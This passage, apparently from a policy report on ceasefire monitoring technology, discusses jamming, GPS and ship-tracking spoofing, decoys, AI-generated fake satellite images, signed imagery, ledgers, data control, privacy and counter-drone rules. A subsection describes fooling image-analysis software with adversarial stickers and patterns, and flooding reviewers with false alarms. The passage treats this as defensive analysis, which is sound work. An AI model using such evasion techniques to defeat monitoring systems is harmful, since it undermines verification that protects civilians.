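The effect of a call also depends on what the officer who answers knows and is willing to admit. In February 2018, American officers in eastern Syria called their Russian counterparts about a force advancing on a base where Americans were stationed. The Russians said none of their troops were involved, and American aircraft and artillery attacked the force, which turned out to include Russian mercenaries. The call did not save the mercenaries, but Moscow's denial that they were its soldiers made it easier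 for both governments to avoid a wider fight.

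## How can monitoring systems be blinded or deceived?

An army that wants to hide a violation can shoot down or jam the monitors' drone, feed it a false position, or disguise what it is filming. The army can also alter the recording, mislead the software that analyses it, or stage an attack and blame the enemy. Soldiers have shot at and jammed monitoring equipment for years, and fake satellite images now spread widely in wartime. Attacks on analysis software are known mainly from experiments.

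### Jamming, and finding the jammer

Satellite navigation is easy to jam because its signals are weak. GPS satellites orbit about 20,200 kilometres up, and radio power falls with the square of the distance. The signal from a transmitter 10 kilometres from a receiver therefore arrives about 4 million times as strong as the signal from a satellite transmitting at the same power.

Finding the jammer is much harder. After the SMM lost a drone near Stepanivka in June 2021, OSCE's *SMM Spot Report 16/2021* (2021) located the source of the interference only to within tens of kilometres. The jammer could therefore have been on either side of the line of contact, and the mission had seen jamming equipment on both.

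European governments have the same difficulty. Poland's telecoms institute recorded major GNSS disruption along the north coast on 63 per cent of days in August 2026 (Parsonson, 2026, *Polish Institute Reports Continued GNSS Disruption Along Country's North Coast*). From 21 to 23 November, interference hit Stockholm, Gotland, Tallinn and Helsinki. The Swedish authorities called it exceptional but had no evidence to blame a particular state (ForUA, 2026, *Росія могла влаштувати GPS-блокаду в Балтійському регіоні, щоб залякати сусідів*). A Danish naval officer pointed mostly to Russia, and an analyst suspected a ship in the Baltic with its tracker off (Katola, 2026, *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*).

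Jamming near the Strait of Hormuz affects up to 1,000 ships a day, and shipping companies are retraining crews in traditional navigation, according to *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026). In August, UKMTO, the British office that tracks threats to shipping, said in its *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) that reports of interference were below their March peak. By 12 November, the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026) was warning that interference had increased in the Gulf and was continuing in the strait.

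Monitors could locate a jammer by comparing its direction from several fixed radio receivers, as long as it doesn't move or switch off before a patrol arrives. Even then, they might not be able to prove who operated it. *Developing Cyber Peacekeeping* (Robinson, Jones and colleagues, 2018) discusses the same problem with cyberattacks. A government can accuse another without revealing its evidence, but peacekeepers need evidence that both sides can inspect. The paper therefore recommends ceasefire terms that require each side to cooperate, because monitors can observe whether they do. For jamming, each side could promise to help find any jammer on its territory, and refusing would be the violation.

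Jamming can also be a clue. The SMM drone that disappeared in October 2018 had met interference while observing a convoy, according to KHPG, a Ukrainian human rights group. Suppose jamming is six times as likely when a convoy is moving as when none is, and analysts had put the chance of a convoy at 5 per cent. Detecting jamming raises that chance to 24 per cent, which is too low for an accusation but a good reason to send a patrol.

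Kemp wants attacks on monitoring equipment to count as ceasefire violations. He also recommends distinctive colours, lights or transponders so that soldiers can recognise a monitor's drone. These protect the drone from being attacked by mistake, but also make it easier to target deliberately. JMIC reports that Iranian attacks and harassment in Hormuz particularly affect ships with their identification signals on.

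### False positions

Spoofing can do more damage than jamming because a spoofed drone keeps flying and reports the wrong position. In June 2017, receivers on at least 20 ships near the Russian port of Novorossiysk showed the ships at an airport well inland. A three-kilometre error in a drone's position could make a legally placed howitzer appear to be in a forbidden area.

Many ground sensors also set their clocks by satellite. If one microphone's clock is a second fast, software that compares a sound's arrival times will miscalculate the difference in distance by 340 metres. Sensors can use their own accurate clocks, but these slowly drift.

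A drone can estimate its position without satellites by measuring its acceleration, but small errors grow quickly. A constant error of *a* metres per second squared shifts the estimate by ½*at*² metres after *t* seconds. With *a* at 0.01, the estimate is off by 18 metres after one minute and by 1.8 kilometres after ten. A camera that matches the ground to a stored map can correct the estimate, but it works poorly at night and over snow or large fields. The Maritime Executive's *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals* proposes using communications satellites and mobile-phone masts instead, but masts near a front line may have no power.

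Europe's Galileo satellites now sign their navigation messages digitally, which makes false messages easier to detect. The signatures don't prevent jamming, and an attacker may still be able to record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay. If a drone's reported position looks suspicious, analysts can check it by finding a landmark from the drone's footage, such as a crossroads or church, on a map.

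Tracking systems can also show vehicles that don't exist. Ships broadcast their identity and position by radio, and public websites map these reports. In November 2026 an Iranian supertanker called the Khat Shekan, or "Line Breaker", appeared on some of these sites and seemed to sail past the American blockade outside Hormuz. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) reports that analysts became suspicious because the ship had no permanent registration number or earlier voyages, and several other tracking services did not show it. Satellite images showed no ship making the reported movements, according to FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026).

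Around the same time, President Trump threatened to sink any Iranian ship that tried to break the blockade. A system that punished violations automatically might have reacted to the Khat Shekan before anyone had looked for it. The opposite error, missing a real ship, is easier to cause because a ship can just turn off its transmitter. UKMTO notes that its traffic map leaves out such ships.

### Decoys and hidden movements

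A sensor can work perfectly and still record a misleading scene. In 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that Ukraine had built wooden copies of American rocket launchers, and Ukrainian officials said Russia had fired at least ten cruise missiles at them. Before its 1998 nuclear tests, which surprised the United States, India moved equipment at night and returned it to the same places by morning so that American satellite images would show no change.

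During a ceasefire, an army could leave dummy howitzers at a storage site while it moved the real ones. It could also put a wooden howitzer in a forbidden area, wait for the monitors to report it and then invite journalists to see the mistake. Monitors can reduce this risk by describing an unconfirmed sighting as "an object resembling a howitzer".

Using several kinds of sensor together makes a convincing decoy more expensive to build. A plywood gun may fool a camera but lack the radar echo of steel, and a parked dummy won't shake a buried cable as a heavy vehicle would. A determined army can add metal to imitate the echo and a heater to fool thermal cameras. Inspectors who arrive unannounced and touch the gun can usually tell whether it is real, but they can't tell what was there the day before, and soldiers may delay them at the gate.

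### Fabricated images

People can now make false satellite images without a decoy or much skill. During the 2025 war between Iran and Israel, the Iranian state-affiliated *Tehran Times* shared an aerial video of Tel Aviv in ruins. According to EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers, the video came from a TikTok account that posts AI-generated fantasy scenes of destruction. Fake satellite images also circulated during that year's fighting between India and Pakistan.

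The *New York Times* found more than 110 AI-generated images and videos in the first two weeks of the American and Israeli war with Iran in 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. The *Tehran Times* posted one pair of satellite images that supposedly showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian attack. DW's *Fact check* (2026) matched the "before" image to a Google Earth picture of a base in Bahrain, taken on 10 February 2025. Chopra's *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* reported that cars were parked in the same positions in both images. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* found that the "after" image also contained SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add to their images.

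But Iran had attacked the base in Bahrain, and DW points to genuine satellite images of the damage. A fake picture of an attack therefore doesn't prove that the attack never happened. During a ceasefire, a violator could use one clumsy fake to discredit true reports of the same attack.

Other fakes contained different mistakes. An account impersonating the Chinese satellite-analysis company MizarVision posted an image of a burning refinery in Qatar, with nearly identical smoke plumes that had apparently been copied and pasted. Another image, which supposedly showed aircraft that Iran had painted on the ground as decoys, had meaningless coordinates. Fact Crescendo's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral "Satellite" Images* found SynthID in this one too.

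Fact-checkers can't rely on mistakes in forged images, because forgers can correct them. PolitiFact explains that SynthID detection only identifies images made with Google's tools, so an image without the watermark may still be fake. General AI detectors also sometimes flag real pictures as AI-generated.

A genuine image of the same place at the same time is much better evidence. The satellite company Vantor used its own images to show that widely shared pictures of a burning terminal at Niamey airport in Niger were fake. But during the Iran war, Planet Labs, another satellite company, lengthened its delay in releasing images of the region from four days to two weeks to keep armies from using them to find targets. This also slowed the exposure of fakes. A ceasefire mission therefore needs guaranteed access to recent images, even when the public has to wait for them.

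### What a signed image proves

A mission can make its images harder to forge by using cameras that digitally sign them. The camera calculates a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one pixel, and signs it with a secret key stored in the camera. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file came from that camera and that nobody has changed it since. Kemp suggests a similar method, a digital watermark for "verified imagery".

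A digital signature shows which camera made the file, but it can't show that the scene was real. Someone could point the camera at a dummy howitzer or at a good screen displaying a fake scene. The camera may also have a flaw. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its image-signing service after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign a picture that another device had taken.

A tamper-evident housing can show that someone has opened the camera to reach the key, but a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested more than 200 kinds of seal and found ways to defeat all of them. A seal therefore mainly delays an intruder and needs regular inspection. It also gives no protection if someone turns the whole camera to face a wall.

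An attacker may replay old recordings instead of faking new ones. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, replayed normal readings to operators while it damaged centrifuges in Iran. Digitally signing each image together with its date and time helps prevent replay if the camera's clock is right. Monitors could also place a lamp in the camera's view and have it flash a random sequence of eight on-or-off signals. An old recording would have only a 1 in 256 chance of matching the sequence. Someone able to edit the video live could still add the correct flashes.

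Once an image leaves the camera, a chain of custody records who received it, when, and what they did with it. The original must be kept, because cropping or compressing an image invalidates an ordinary digital signature. The record makes secret changes harder, but it can't stop an authorised analyst from choosing only the images that suit one side.

None of these measures helps if the images can't leave the site. CSIS's *Securing the Digital and Orbital Frontiers in Ukraine* reports that Russia began its 2022 invasion with a cyberattack on the satellite network Viasat. Cameras should therefore keep a copy of their images on site, preferably in a second box some distance away.

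### Misleading the analysis software

An attacker can also exploit weaknesses in the software that interprets images. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign, and an image classifier classified it as a speed-limit sign. In 2022, Andrew Du and colleagues found that printed patterns on or around cars made the cars harder for software to detect from above. No army is publicly known to have done this to a ceasefire mission, but similar patterns might also make howitzers harder to detect from above.

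A second program may not help much, because a pattern that fools one often fools others with similar training. People are harder to fool this way, but they normally see only the images that the software has flagged. A mission should therefore also show them a random sample of the images in which the software found nothing. If 1 per cent of those images contain a vehicle hidden from the software by an attack, a reviewer who looks at 200 has an 87 per cent chance of seeing at least one. The chance is much lower if the army hides only a few vehicles.

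An army could also overload the analysts who review alarms by setting off many small explosions. If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, 300 in a day would take 50 hours of analysts' time. The mission could respond by checking only a sample of the minor alarms, but it might then miss a real attack.

The parties may ask to inspect the software before they trust it, but the more they know about it, the more easily they can design something it will miss. One compromise would be to let both sides test it on images neither has seen, without giving them a copy of the software.

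### Staged attacks

On 18 February 2022, days before Russia's invasion, separatists in eastern Ukraine published a video of what they said was an attack by Polish-speaking saboteurs on a chlorine tank. Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public evidence, found that the file dated from 8 February and that its soundtrack contained explosions from a 2010 video of a Finnish military exercise. A more careful forger would have changed the date and recorded new sounds, but independent microphones near the tank could still have shown that no such explosions took place that day.

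Microphones are less useful for detecting a staged attack when the explosions are real. Most historians now think the Soviet Union staged the shelling of Mainila, a Soviet village near the Finnish border, on 26 November 1939. The Soviets blamed Finnish artillery, but Finnish border guards had observed the shelling and worked out that it came from the Soviet side. Finland proposed a joint inquiry, but the Soviet government refused and invaded Finland four days after the shelling.

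Good evidence of where the shells came from did not prevent the Soviet invasion of Finland, because the Soviet leadership wanted a pretext for war. Such evidence would be more useful in a ceasefire that both governments want to keep, where it could stop a small group from restarting the war.

### Would a shared ledger help?

Kemp suggests that blockchain could increase confidence in monitoring data. A blockchain is a list of records that several parties each keep a copy of. Each new block of entries includes a hash of the block before it, so anyone who changes an old entry also has to change every later block, and the altered copy will no longer match the others.

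The ledger can store hashes of the images instead of the images themselves. A common type of hash is 32 bytes long, so the hashes of 10,000 files would fill only 320 kilobytes. The mission could keep the location of a weapons store confidential and still prove months later that nobody had changed the picture of it.

The table shows what this would achieve for a video of the mortar round in the garden.

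| What goes wrong | Would the ledger reveal it? |
|---|---|
| An employee edits the video a week later | Yes, because its hash no longer matches |
| The two armies produce different versions | Yes, if one version matches the original hash |
| Someone deletes the video | It shows that the video existed, but can't restore it |
| Soldiers jam the drone before it starts filming | No, although a scheduled flight without a video would look suspicious |
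| Someone submits a forged video as the original | No, because the ledger stores the hash of the forgery |
| The crew fires from the enemy's side to blame them | No, because the video itself is genuine |

The ledger therefore prevents anyone from secretly changing a recording after it has been entered. This matters because Kemp expects parties to try to hack into the data to hide violations or discredit the enemy. But a ceasefire has only a few participants, and they know each other, so a simpler method would give most of the same protection. Each evening the mission could send both armies and a third party a single hash calculated from all of that day's files. The next check would reveal any changes made after that, but not those made earlier in the day.

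Kemp also describes a proposal for every authorised drone to broadcast a rapidly changing digital signature that a shared ledger can confirm. Any drone without a valid signature would set off an alarm. The secret key inside the drone makes its signature hard to forge, while the ledger mainly gives everyone the same list of authorised drones. A soldier who captured a working drone could use its key until the monitors cancelled it. Jamming could also block the signature, so that a monitor's own drone looked like an intruder and soldiers shot it down.

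## Who should own the sensors and control the data?

The owner of a monitoring system can hide a violation without hacking it, by pointing the camera elsewhere, leaving a recording out of the report or switching the system off. A ceasefire is probably safest when both sides can see the same recordings and no single government or company can cut off the supply, but that is hard to arrange.

### Four ways to run the system

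The opposing armies can each watch the other, a guarantor state or an international body can run the system, or private companies can supply it as a service. The table shows who has control in each case.

| Arrangement | Who can switch it off | Who sees the raw data | Who can edit the findings | Who gains military intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each side watches the other | Each army, for its own sensors | The army that collected it | Each army | Both armies, about each other |
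| A guarantor state runs it | The guarantor's government | The guarantor and anyone it chooses | The guarantor | The guarantor and its allies |
| An international body runs it | Member states, through the mandate or budget | The body's staff | Its headquarters | Officially nobody, but staff may leak |
| Private companies supply it | The company, or a government with power over it | The company and its customer | The customer, from whatever the company supplies | The customer, and possibly the company's home government |

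Most real systems have mixed ownership. The SMM was an international mission, but a company flew its long-range drones and the European Union supplied many of its satellite images. Kemp notes that hiring contractors raises further questions, such as who gives them orders and who is responsible for their safety.

Letting each side monitor the other has the advantage that no outsider can end the monitoring. Russia and Ukraine have plenty of drones and sensors, so they could start monitoring on the first day of a truce. But Kemp finds it hard to imagine the two armies exchanging information and following up incidents without a third party, and warns that their accusations could restart the fighting. In April 2025, Russia declared a 30-hour Easter truce without agreeing terms with Ukraine. Each side accused the other of violations, according to Swissinfo's *No peace without oversight*, but neither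 had a record that the other would accept.

The armies' own recordings could still be useful if both gave them unedited to a third party. If one army left out the minute in which its mortar fired, the other army's microphones would probably have recorded it.

### When a guarantor stops sharing

A powerful guarantor can make its findings matter, as the United States did in Sinai, but it can also withdraw. In March 2025, after President Trump and President Zelensky had argued in front of reporters at the White House, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine, which Euronews' *Could the US cut Ukraine off from vital military intelligence again?* (2026) describes as a brief cut-off during a diplomatic confrontation. The United States also suspended Ukraine's access to a government service that provided commercial satellite images, including those of Maxar (now Vantor). The satellites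 still worked, but the US government had paid for the images and could decide who saw them. Sharing resumed on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

In October 2026, the United States again threatened to stop sharing intelligence with Ukraine. NV's *Zelenskyy confirms Washington threatened to halt intelligence sharing* reports that the United States wanted Ukraine to stop striking Russian oil refineries and had not carried out the threat by 13 October. The next day, Ukrainian officials said the United States appeared to have stopped sharing some key intelligence, as Livingstone (2026) reported in *Ukrainian officials blame Pentagon for withholding life-saving intel from Kyiv*.

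Neither dispute was about monitoring a ceasefire, but a guarantor that ran the monitoring would have the same power and might use it in a quarrel unrelated to the truce. Cutting off only one side would be more dangerous than shutting down the whole system, because the other side could prepare an attack knowing that its enemy saw less.

### What private suppliers can withhold

Ukraine's drones rely heavily on Starshield, the military version of the Starlink satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. On the night of 13 October 2026, new limits on how fast a terminal could move disrupted the service. The limits came without warning and also affected logistics and reconnaissance, according to The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*.

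Troops near Huliaipole, in the Zaporizhzhia region, reported losing contact with drones for 10 to 20 seconds when the drones reached about 110 to 120 kilometres an hour. One drone unit there cancelled several missions on 14 October (UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Cancels Drone Missions as Starlink Restrictions Disrupt Battlefield Communications*). At 115 kilometres an hour, a drone travels 320 to 640 metres during such a break, so a monitor's drone might cross much of a village before its operator saw another picture. Flying more slowly would keep the connection but make the drone easier to shoot down.

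The limits lasted more than a week. On 24 October Ukraine's defence minister said connections were stable even above 400 kilometres an hour, according to ABC News' *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown* (2026). It remained unclear who had ordered the limits. Trump denied making the decision and said Musk wasn't to blame either. Vice President Vance hinted that the White House had coordinated with Musk, while the secretaries of state and defence denied any government involvement.

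Musk then acknowledged that SpaceX had slowed civilian Starlink, and said Ukraine had broken its terms of service by using it for drone strikes. He maintained that the US government controlled any changes to Starshield. An adviser to Zelensky replied that such strikes were impossible because civilian Starlink already stopped working in Ukraine above 70 to 90 kilometres an hour (ABC News' *Ukraine disputes Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms of service* (2026)).

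Under its published terms, Starlink isn't meant for use with offensive or defensive weapons, as Silverman (2026) reports in *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes*. A monitor's unarmed camera drone would not break that rule, but a speed limit would affect both kinds of drone equally. A mission could require advance notice of such changes in its contract, although this might not help if the supplier's government ordered the change.

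Access to satellite images has also become less certain. Planet Labs delayed its images during the Iran war but had restored its Middle East service by early July 2026 (SatNews, *Breaking Orbital Silence*, 2026). In November, however, *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) relayed a *New York Times* report that the Trump administration was pressing companies to withhold high-resolution images of war zones. The headline gives concealment as the motive, while American officials and members of Congress are concerned that Iran uses the images to target US bases (NEWSru.co.il, *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока*, 2026). Both motives are plausible, and a ceasefire mission that lost its images would struggle to tell which one applied.

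Buying from another country may not solve the problem. In July 2026 the EU began holding back its Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 satellite images of parts of the Middle East for 24 hours, instead of releasing them within a few hours as usual. The United States requested the delay on 26 May, and the foreign ministers of all 27 member states agreed to it on 13 July, according to InternetUA's *ЄС відклав оприлюднення супутникових знімків Близького Сходу через запит США* (2026). Researchers rely on Sentinel-1 to map damage in Ukraine and Gaza.

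A mission needs suppliers that answer to different governments, because a second supplier helps little if both follow requests from the same government. The mission also needs some cameras and microphones of its own.

### When monitors look like spies

An international body has less to gain from the data than a guarantor at war with one side's ally. But armies may still see its monitors as spies, a lesson Kemp draws from the SMM. For example, a camera that checks whether a howitzer has left storage also records where the howitzer is, which the enemy could use to target it.

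Both sides were suspicious of the SMM. Russian citizens worked as monitors, which worried many Ukrainians, and in 2018 the German broadcaster ARD reported that Russian intelligence had obtained internal mission documents. After the 2022 invasion, the Russian-backed authorities in Donetsk and Luhansk accused the mission of helping Ukrainian forces, including with its cameras. Courts under Russian control later sentenced three Ukrainian members of the mission's staff to 13 or 14 years in prison for treason or espionage. The OSCE rejected the charges and demanded their release.

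These accusations don't show that the mission's drones or cameras served either army. The reported leak is better evidence of a security failure than of bias, and a Russian-controlled court is a poor judge of whether the staff were spies. But even false accusations give a commander who believes them a reason to shoot at monitoring cameras.

Choosing an organisation other than the OSCE might help. Sticher told Swissinfo that Ukrainian scepticism makes the OSCE a less than ideal candidate, but that no existing body could easily take over. She suggests a new institution or a coalition of willing countries, if both sides accept it. Monitors' nationalities matter too, but excluding every country with an interest in the war would leave few with the necessary equipment.

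### How soon should the public see the data?

Publishing sensor data live would do the most to inform people and might also deter violations. Journalists could ask a government about an attack the same evening, and villagers could decide whether to stay in their cellars. But if a public map showed each impact to within a few metres, a mortar crew that had missed could use it to correct the next shot.

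Delaying publication protects troops that move often, but even a long delay does little to protect an ammunition depot that rarely moves. Suppose a mortar crew changes position at random times, on average every six hours. The chance that it is still there after *t* hours is *e*^(−*t*/6), which is 85 per cent after one hour but only 2 per cent after 24. A depot that moves on average every 60 days has a 98 per cent chance of still being there after a day and a 79 per cent chance after two weeks.

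Publishing a less precise location helps protect fixed targets. If a report places a weapon only within a square five kilometres across, gunners have 25 square kilometres to search. They would need more than 3,000 shells to cover that area if each shell affected everything within 50 metres. But the square may include several villages or both sides of the line of contact, so the public can't tell who broke the truce.

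The risk also depends on what each army already knows. An army with its own satellites gains little from published images, while one without them could gain a lot, so equal access can change the military balance. As a compromise, Ukraine's military told journalists in 2022 to wait three hours before publishing pictures of a strike on a civilian site and 12 hours for a military one. A ceasefire mission could set different delays for different kinds of information. For example, it could warn residents of shelling immediately without giving anyone coordinates.

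### A shared centre in a third country

Kemp proposes a fusion centre, an office that combines the recordings from every sensor, and suggests that it could be in a third country. Both sides could add and use information, and impartial analysts would help interpret it. Kemp does not specify how much each side should see or who should have the final say. The following design is one way to settle those questions.

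Cameras and microphones in the buffer zone send their raw recordings to both armies and the centre at the same time. This gives away little military information, because neither army should have troops there. Recordings from further back stay at the centre, since they could show where guns and depots are. An officer from each side and an analyst from a third country view them together in a room without telephones, and nobody can take copies away.

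Suppose the mortar round lands in the garden at 22:04. Within a minute, the software alerts both armies and the centre to a possible explosion. Officers on both sides can listen to the recording. The microphone data suggest the round was fired from a field four kilometres to the north-west, outside the buffer zone, so the team at the centre opens that evening's drone footage of the field. The team must enter the incident number to open the footage, and the system logs each person's name, the time and what they viewed.

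Both governments receive the access log every day. If shells hit a depot two hours after an officer looked at pictures of it, investigators can start with the log. It doesn't prove the officer passed on the location, and it can't stop anyone from memorising a grid reference. Requiring an incident number at least makes it harder to browse the enemy's positions without a reason.

The third-country analyst has three days to write a finding. Each side can attach an objection but can't change or delete the finding. The public gets the time, type of weapon and approximate location after 24 hours, and the finding once it is ready. Exact coordinates and suitable images follow after 30 days, unless they would reveal a depot or position still in use.

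The Black Sea Grain Initiative of 2022 is a precedent for bringing both sides together in one centre. Officials from Russia, Ukraine, Türkiye and the UN worked together in Istanbul to register, monitor and inspect ships carrying Ukrainian grain. This shows that the two governments could cooperate during the war when both expected to benefit. But inspections slowed in 2023, Ukraine accused Russia of deliberate delays, and Russia left the deal that July. A fusion centre should therefore be able to keep working and issue findings if one side's officers stay away.

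The host country would still have power over the centre, since it could refuse visas or close the building. Keeping an encrypted copy of the archive in a second country would reduce that risk. The centre also needs a plan in case the truce collapses, when its records would become a valuable list of targets. It should be able to end both armies' access at the same time, although it can't erase what their officers have already learned.

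### People who live under the cameras

Governments and armed groups consent to monitoring, but the people whose homes appear in the recordings usually don't get a choice. A resident can refuse to talk to a patrol, but can't easily avoid a camera above the only road to the shops. Small drones have frightened Ukrainian civilians for years, and Kemp wants human monitors to explain what the mission's drones are for. A mission could also show residents what a camera covers before switching it on, and block out windows and gardens it doesn't need to watch. But letting every household veto a camera would leave gaps that soldiers could use.

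In Hebron, in the occupied West Bank, one side's army monitors civilians with its own cameras. *Algorithmic State Violence* (Goodfriend, 2023) draws on interviews with Palestinian residents and Israeli military personnel, and on testimony from former soldiers. The Israeli army had installed face-recognition cameras and connected them to Blue Wolf, an app that lets soldiers look up Palestinians in a database. The database gave each person a red, yellow or green security rating, and most of the people in it had not agreed to be there. In early 2022 soldiers were still adding scores of people a day, sometimes by photographing children outside schools or making families leave their homes to have their pictures taken.

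The way this system grew is relevant to ceasefire missions, even though its cameras support a military occupation and a mission would have no need to rate civilians. Israel introduced biometric identity cards in 1999, promising Palestinian workers from Gaza easier crossings. By 2004 all Palestinian workers in Gaza and the West Bank had them, and in 2019 biometric cameras at major crossings began covering everyone who passed. A retired general told Goodfriend that biometrics helped the army find the right people and leave everyone else alone. He now works with a company that sells body cameras with face recognition to police forces and armies around the world.

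A ceasefire mission can limit this risk by not recording identifiable faces. Under a common standard for security cameras, an operator needs about 25 pixels per metre to detect a person and 250 to identify a stranger. A camera with an image 3,840 pixels wide could detect people across 154 metres of road but identify them across only 15. At 25 pixels per metre, a metre-long rifle would span 25 pixels, which is often enough to notice it. However, the mission would be less able to identify a gunman, and neighbours might still recognise someone by their car or front door.

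Recordings can also harm people long after the mission made them. During the earlier conflict in eastern Ukraine, the government could suspend the pensions of displaced people who spent more than 60 days in separatist-held areas. If officials had obtained footage from a crossing point, they could have used it to stop someone's pension, even though the camera was meant to record shooting. Police might want the footage to find smugglers or men avoiding conscription, and courts might want it for war-crimes trials. The mission should refuse routine police requests, but it should not destroy the only evidence of an attack on a village.

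One solution is to delete ordinary footage after 30 days and keep recordings of serious incidents in a sealed archive, which courts could use under agreed rules. If a thief copied everything on the system, 30 days of ordinary footage would expose far less of people's lives than three years of it. Deletion has to be automatic, because staff can always find a reason to keep a recording longer.

Even an organisation that means to protect people may lose control of their data. In 2021 Human Rights Watch reported that the UN refugee agency had collected personal information from Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, and that Bangladesh had passed it to Myanmar, the country they had fled. The agency said it had asked for consent, but most of the refugees Human Rights Watch interviewed did not remember being asked. A ceasefire agreement should therefore settle who gets the cameras and the archive when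 the mission ends. The SMM had to leave Ukraine within days, and a mission in that position would have little time to wipe its equipment.

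## How can unauthorised drones be kept out of a buffer zone?

Stopping drones is the most developed form of nonlethal enforcement at a ceasefire. Drones carry no one, so monitors can jam them or catch them in nets without using force against a person. Small drones are also a likely way to break a truce, because they are cheap and whoever sends one can deny it. The war in Ukraine has given armies a great deal of practice at bringing them down.

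UN missions already need protection from drones. The UN Department of Operational Support's *Counter Unmanned Aerial System (C-UAS) Equipment* (2026) notes that drones have recently killed people at the mission in Abyei. According to Global Issues' *UN peacekeeping missions under strain as funding cuts and new threats grow* (2026), drones also forced the mission to abandon key positions, including a logistics base, and UN officials now doubt how well it can monitor the demilitarised zone there.

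### Rules that make an intruder easy to recognise

Monitors can't call a drone unauthorised until an agreement settles which flights are allowed. Ideally, Kemp would have both armies keep all their drones out of the buffer zone. A weaker rule would ban their drones only below an agreed altitude, such as 3,000 metres, so the armies could keep watching each other from above while the monitors used the air below. But a drone diving at 200 kilometres an hour would reach the ground from 3,000 metres in under a minute, so the full ban would protect people in the zone better. The full ban is also simpler to check, because monitors wouldn't have to measure a drone's altitude. If a radar misjudges the upward angle to a drone 10 kilometres away by one degree, its altitude reading will be off by about 175 metres.

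Both armies would also pull their jammers and air-defence weapons back far enough that they could not threaten drones over the zone. The monitors would fly their own marked drones on a few reserved radio channels, which Kemp calls "green lanes". The listening posts along the edge would flag any other transmission and record it with the time, radar tracks and camera footage, so that both sides could review the incident afterwards.

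The changing digital signatures in Kemp's scheme could work like the codes that banks use for logging in. A permitted drone calculates a code from a secret key and the time of day, and broadcasts a new one every few seconds. A listening post checks the code against the list of permitted drones. An intruder might record a code and rebroadcast it before it expires, so the drone should also broadcast its position, which the post can compare with the radar track. If one signature seems to come from two places, one of the drones is an impostor.

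A missing signature is weaker evidence, because the drone may belong to a farmer, or to the monitors themselves if its transmitter has failed, and a radar may even have picked up a large bird. A paper for the UN's equipment working group (UN Department of Operational Support, 2025) separates unknown, suspect and hostile drones. A ceasefire mission needs the same distinction, because it should look at an unknown drone before acting against it.

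President Zelensky dismissed the idea of a buffer zone when European leaders were reportedly considering one 40 kilometres wide, saying that drones had already created a "dead zone" along the front, according to Arise News' *Zelensky Rejects Buffer Zone Proposal, Calls It Outdated In Drone-Dominated War*. Drones do already keep the armies apart, but they do it by attacking people who move there, and a ceasefire can't rely on that. If anything, his point shows that the rules on drones matter more than the width of the zone.

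### Finding the drone

Radio receivers are the most useful sensors while the drone and its pilot are transmitting. They can locate both, which helps establish who is responsible for the flight, and they send out no signals that an army might mistake for a weapon's radar. They can't detect a drone that isn't transmitting.

Radar can detect small drones, but they return a weak echo. Detection range varies with the fourth root of the area the target presents to the radar. If a light aircraft presents one square metre and a small drone a hundredth of that, a radar that detects the aircraft at 30 kilometres will detect the drone at about 9.5 kilometres. Software can tell many drones from birds by their speed and the flicker that spinning rotors add to the echo. Microphones help in towns but have a very short range and track drones poorly. Cameras are best for identifying a drone and seeing whether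 it carries anything.

Software can combine the data from these sensors into one picture. In October 2026 Ukraine offered ten northern European countries its detection equipment and a system that merges data from several sources in real time, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Offers Interceptor Drones and Air Defense Technology to JEF*.

The UN Secretariat's *Counter Unmanned Aerial System (C-UAS) Equipment* (2025) proposes minimum ranges for peacekeepers' equipment. A handheld system should detect a drone at 100 metres and identify it at 50. The distances are 500 and 300 metres for a vehicle-mounted system, and 1,000 and 500 for a fixed one. An attack drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 50 metres in 1.8 seconds, so a soldier whose equipment only met the handheld minimum would have almost no time to decide what to do. The same drone would take 18 seconds to cover the 500 metres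 at which a fixed system should identify it.

Detecting drones at the edge of the zone gives monitors more time. If the zone is 15 kilometres wide and a patrol is in the middle, the same drone needs four and a half minutes to reach the patrol. But long edges are expensive to cover. Fixed systems with a range of 1,000 metres could stand at most 2 kilometres apart, so 100 kilometres of edge would need at least 50. At the Secretariat's estimate of $750,000 for a fixed system with a jammer, 50 would cost $37.5 million. Equipment with a longer range would need fewer sites, and a mission could put jammers at only some of them.

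### From a telephone call to a jammer

The first response should usually be a warning. Software can alert the monitors and both armies within seconds, and a monitor can then telephone the liaison officer on the side the drone came from. If the flight was a mistake, the pilot can turn back without loss to either side. Four and a half minutes is enough for this only if the officer answers promptly and can reach the pilot.

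The next step is jamming, which blocks the radio commands that a drone receives from its pilot. Many commercial drones then land or fly home, but simple attack drones usually aren't programmed to do either and crash. For a ceasefire, the best result is that the drone flies home, because it leaves no wreckage for the parties to dispute.

Whether a jammer works depends on where the pilot is. Over open ground, its range against a drone is roughly

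*d*ⱼ = *d*ₚ × √(*P*ⱼ / (*k* × *P*ₚ))

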